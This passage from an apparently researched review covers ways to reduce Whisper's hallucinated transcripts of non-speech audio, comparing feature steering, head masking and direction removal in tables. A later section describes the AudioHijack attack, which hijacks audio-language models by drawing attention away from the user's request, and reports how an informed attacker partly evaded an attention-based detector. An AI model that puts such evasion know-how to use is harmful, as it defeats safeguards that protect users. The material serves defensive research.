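The size of each adjustment depended on the feature's average value. For example, if a feature averages 0.2 and the steering strength is 3, steering lowers or raises it by 0.6.

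The table shows the study's main results for each model. The first row gives the share of about 27,000 new non-speech recordings that Whisper treated as speech. The English rows give word error rates, and the Chinese rows give character error rates. FLEURS and AISHELL-1 are collections of recordings of people reading aloud.

| Test | Small, before | Small, steered | Large-v3, before | Large-v3, steered |
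|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-speech recordings | 72.63% | 14.11% | 86.88% | 27.33% |
| English, LibriSpeech clean | 3.50% | 4.45% | 2.11% | 3.70% |
| English, LibriSpeech difficult | 10.28% | 11.34% | 4.02% | 7.58% |
| English, FLEURS | 9.60% | 12.38% | 5.75% | 8.73% |
| Chinese, FLEURS | 21.96% | 79.01% | 9.29% | 59.92% |
| Chinese, AISHELL-1 | 26.98% | 92.98% | 10.54% | 66.24% |

Aparin and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on speech as small, but steering two layers of large-v3 raised its English error rates by between half and nine tenths. Steering only the last layer avoided most of that increase, with LibriSpeech error rates of 2.38% on clean speech and 4.87% on difficult speech, and gave a rate of 29.03% on non-speech recordings.

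Steering made both models almost useless in Chinese. The autoencoders had not been trained on Chinese speech, and even without steering, inserting one into large-v3 roughly doubled the character error rate, averaged over the layers.

Aparin and colleagues also define a hallucination by Whisper's scores instead of its text. Whisper discards a segment if it estimates a high probability of no speech and has low confidence in the words it wrote. The study counted every non-speech recording that would pass this filter as a hallucination. Steering therefore helps if the filter is running, but Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program companies use to run models, doesn't offer the filter's thresholds.

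### Removing a direction from the decoder

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, intervened in the decoder without an autoencoder. They compared its internal numbers for non-speech sounds that produced text with those for sounds that Whisper correctly rejected, and found the few directions in which the two groups differed most. During transcription, they removed the part of the decoder's state $h$ that lay along those directions:

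$$h' = h - \alpha\,(hB^{\top})B$$

The rows of $B$ are the directions, and $\alpha$ sets how much to remove. If the state were $(3, 4)$ and the direction were $(1, 0)$, removing the state's entire component along that direction would leave $(0, 4)$. For large-v3, four directions in one layer were enough. A gentler version, called gated, made the change only when Whisper already estimated at least a 5% probability of no speech.

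The methods are hard to compare because each study counts hallucinations differently. The table shows results for large-v3 on the UrbanSound8K noise clips, along with the word error rate on clean LibriSpeech recordings.

| Method | Hallucination rate, before and after | Word error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Masking three head numbers | 99.97% → 24.10% | 2.12% → 3.57% |
| Retraining those heads | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% |
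| Steering, last encoder layer | 95.98% → 30.68% | 2.11% → 2.38% |
| Steering, two encoder layers | 95.98% → 19.88% | 2.11% → 3.70% |
| Removing directions, gated | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% |
| Removing directions, always | 76.08% → 0.87% | 4.06% → 12.95% |

The starting rates differ, even though the model and the clips are the same, because Wang and colleagues counted any text, whereas Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala counted only text that remained after Whisper's no-speech filter. The versions in the last two rows have low rates, but they also discard some real speech, and the word error rate only partly reflects this loss. The gated version discarded 2.86% of the clean speech recordings entirely, and the other discarded 10.5%.

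A separate speech detector prevented hallucinations almost as well as the gated method, without using the model's internals. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested WhisperX, which removes non-speech sections before transcription. Its hallucination rate averaged 5.24% across three collections of sounds, compared with 4.09% for the gated method. It discarded no real speech, and its word error rate on clean speech was only 2.67%. A separate detector is probably the better choice for anyone who can add one.

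### Detecting an attack from attention weights

Attention weights can also reveal an attack. AudioHijack succeeds partly by drawing an audio-language model's attention away from the user's request. Chen and colleagues built a detector that measures this shift. For every head in every layer, it subtracts the response's attention to the user's request from its attention to the recording. A simple classifier then separates normal responses from hijacked ones.

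The detector had a precision of 0.98 (98% of its alarms were correct) and a recall of 0.93 (it caught 93% of attacks). Precision would be much lower in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. If half of the test recordings were attacks, the detector raised false alarms on about 2% of harmless recordings. At that rate, if one recording in a thousand were an attack, it would raise about 20 false alarms for each attack it caught.

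Chen and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the detector and lowered the amount of attention the altered recording had to attract. Precision fell to 0.90, and the detector missed 31% of attacks instead of 7%. The attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points. This attacker changed only one setting, and someone who optimised the recording directly against the detector might evade it more often, as informed attackers did with several earlier defences.

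The repairs for hallucination don't face this problem, because traffic noise doesn't adapt to evade them. A repair can rely on an imperfect signal as long as the sounds in use resemble those in the tests, but it can fail when conditions change, as steering did with Chinese speech. None of the Whisper studies tested its repair against adversarial audio. A model that has become more likely to return an empty transcript might even be easier for an attacker to silence, but nobody has shown this.

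### Causes and correlates

Masking and steering provide better evidence of causes than DeepStellar's similarity scores do, because the researchers changed the network and observed the result. If masking some heads removes three quarters of the invented text, those heads must contribute to it in some way, but the problem may start elsewhere in the network and only pass through them.

The effects of the heads also aren't additive. Masking heads 1 and 11 together left more hallucinations than masking head 1 alone, which would be odd if each were an independent source of invented text. Zolkepli's results suggest that attention isn't the only part of the model involved. In the smallest retraining runs with spoken phrases, models with only the attention parts adjusted still invented words on 80% to 91% of real recordings without speech. Adjusting the feed-forward parts too, which process each position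 separately, reduced this to between 70% and 76%. The second group had almost twice as many adjustable parameters, though, which may explain some of the difference.

Aparin and colleagues conclude from their steering results that hallucinations are already reflected in the encoder, before the decoder produces any text. That is plausible, but changes to the decoder worked too, so a successful repair in one place doesn't show that the fault is there. A falling hallucination rate may also mean that the model has stopped working. When the team steered the first layer of the small model, the rate dropped to 0.89%, but the word error rate on clean speech rose to 124%.

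The small number of steered features can also be misleading. Ten features were enough to change large-v3's behaviour, but in the earlier autoencoder study, erasing the spoken letter "A" almost completely required removing 1,152 features, about 19% of the total. Steering a few features may therefore influence information that is spread across many more. The heads and features are best understood as ways to affect hallucinations, not as a full explanation of how they arise.

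AudioHijack's attention shift is closer to a correlate of the attack's success than a cause. The shift helps, but the attack worked nearly as well with a smaller shift, so a normal attention pattern doesn't prove that a recording is safe.

### Closed commercial models

All these methods need access to a model's parameters or internal values. Customers who send recordings to a closed service receive only text, so they can't mask a head or read an attention weight. The company that runs the service could do both, but the studies don't show whether any company does.

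Even a company with full access couldn't just copy the settings, because Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala had to choose a different layer and number of directions for each size of Whisper. Features differ even more between models. Aparin and colleagues compared Whisper with HuBERT, a speech model trained differently, and found matches for only 180 of 6,144 features in the last layer, whereas two autoencoders trained on the same HuBERT layer from different random starting points shared 3,164. A company would therefore have to repeat the search on its own model, where hallucinations might depend on different parts or be much rarer. For example, Conformer-CTC, a recogniser without Whisper's kind of decoder, wrote text for only 13.52% of the city noise clips before any repair.

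If a voice agent has a published version, as Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal does, a customer could run the public model alongside the service and inspect its attention. AudioHijack's recordings work on both the public model and the service, but Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the attention-based detector would work in this setup. Customers can guard against ordinary hallucinations more simply by using a speech detector, which needs only the recording, to remove silence and noise before the upload.
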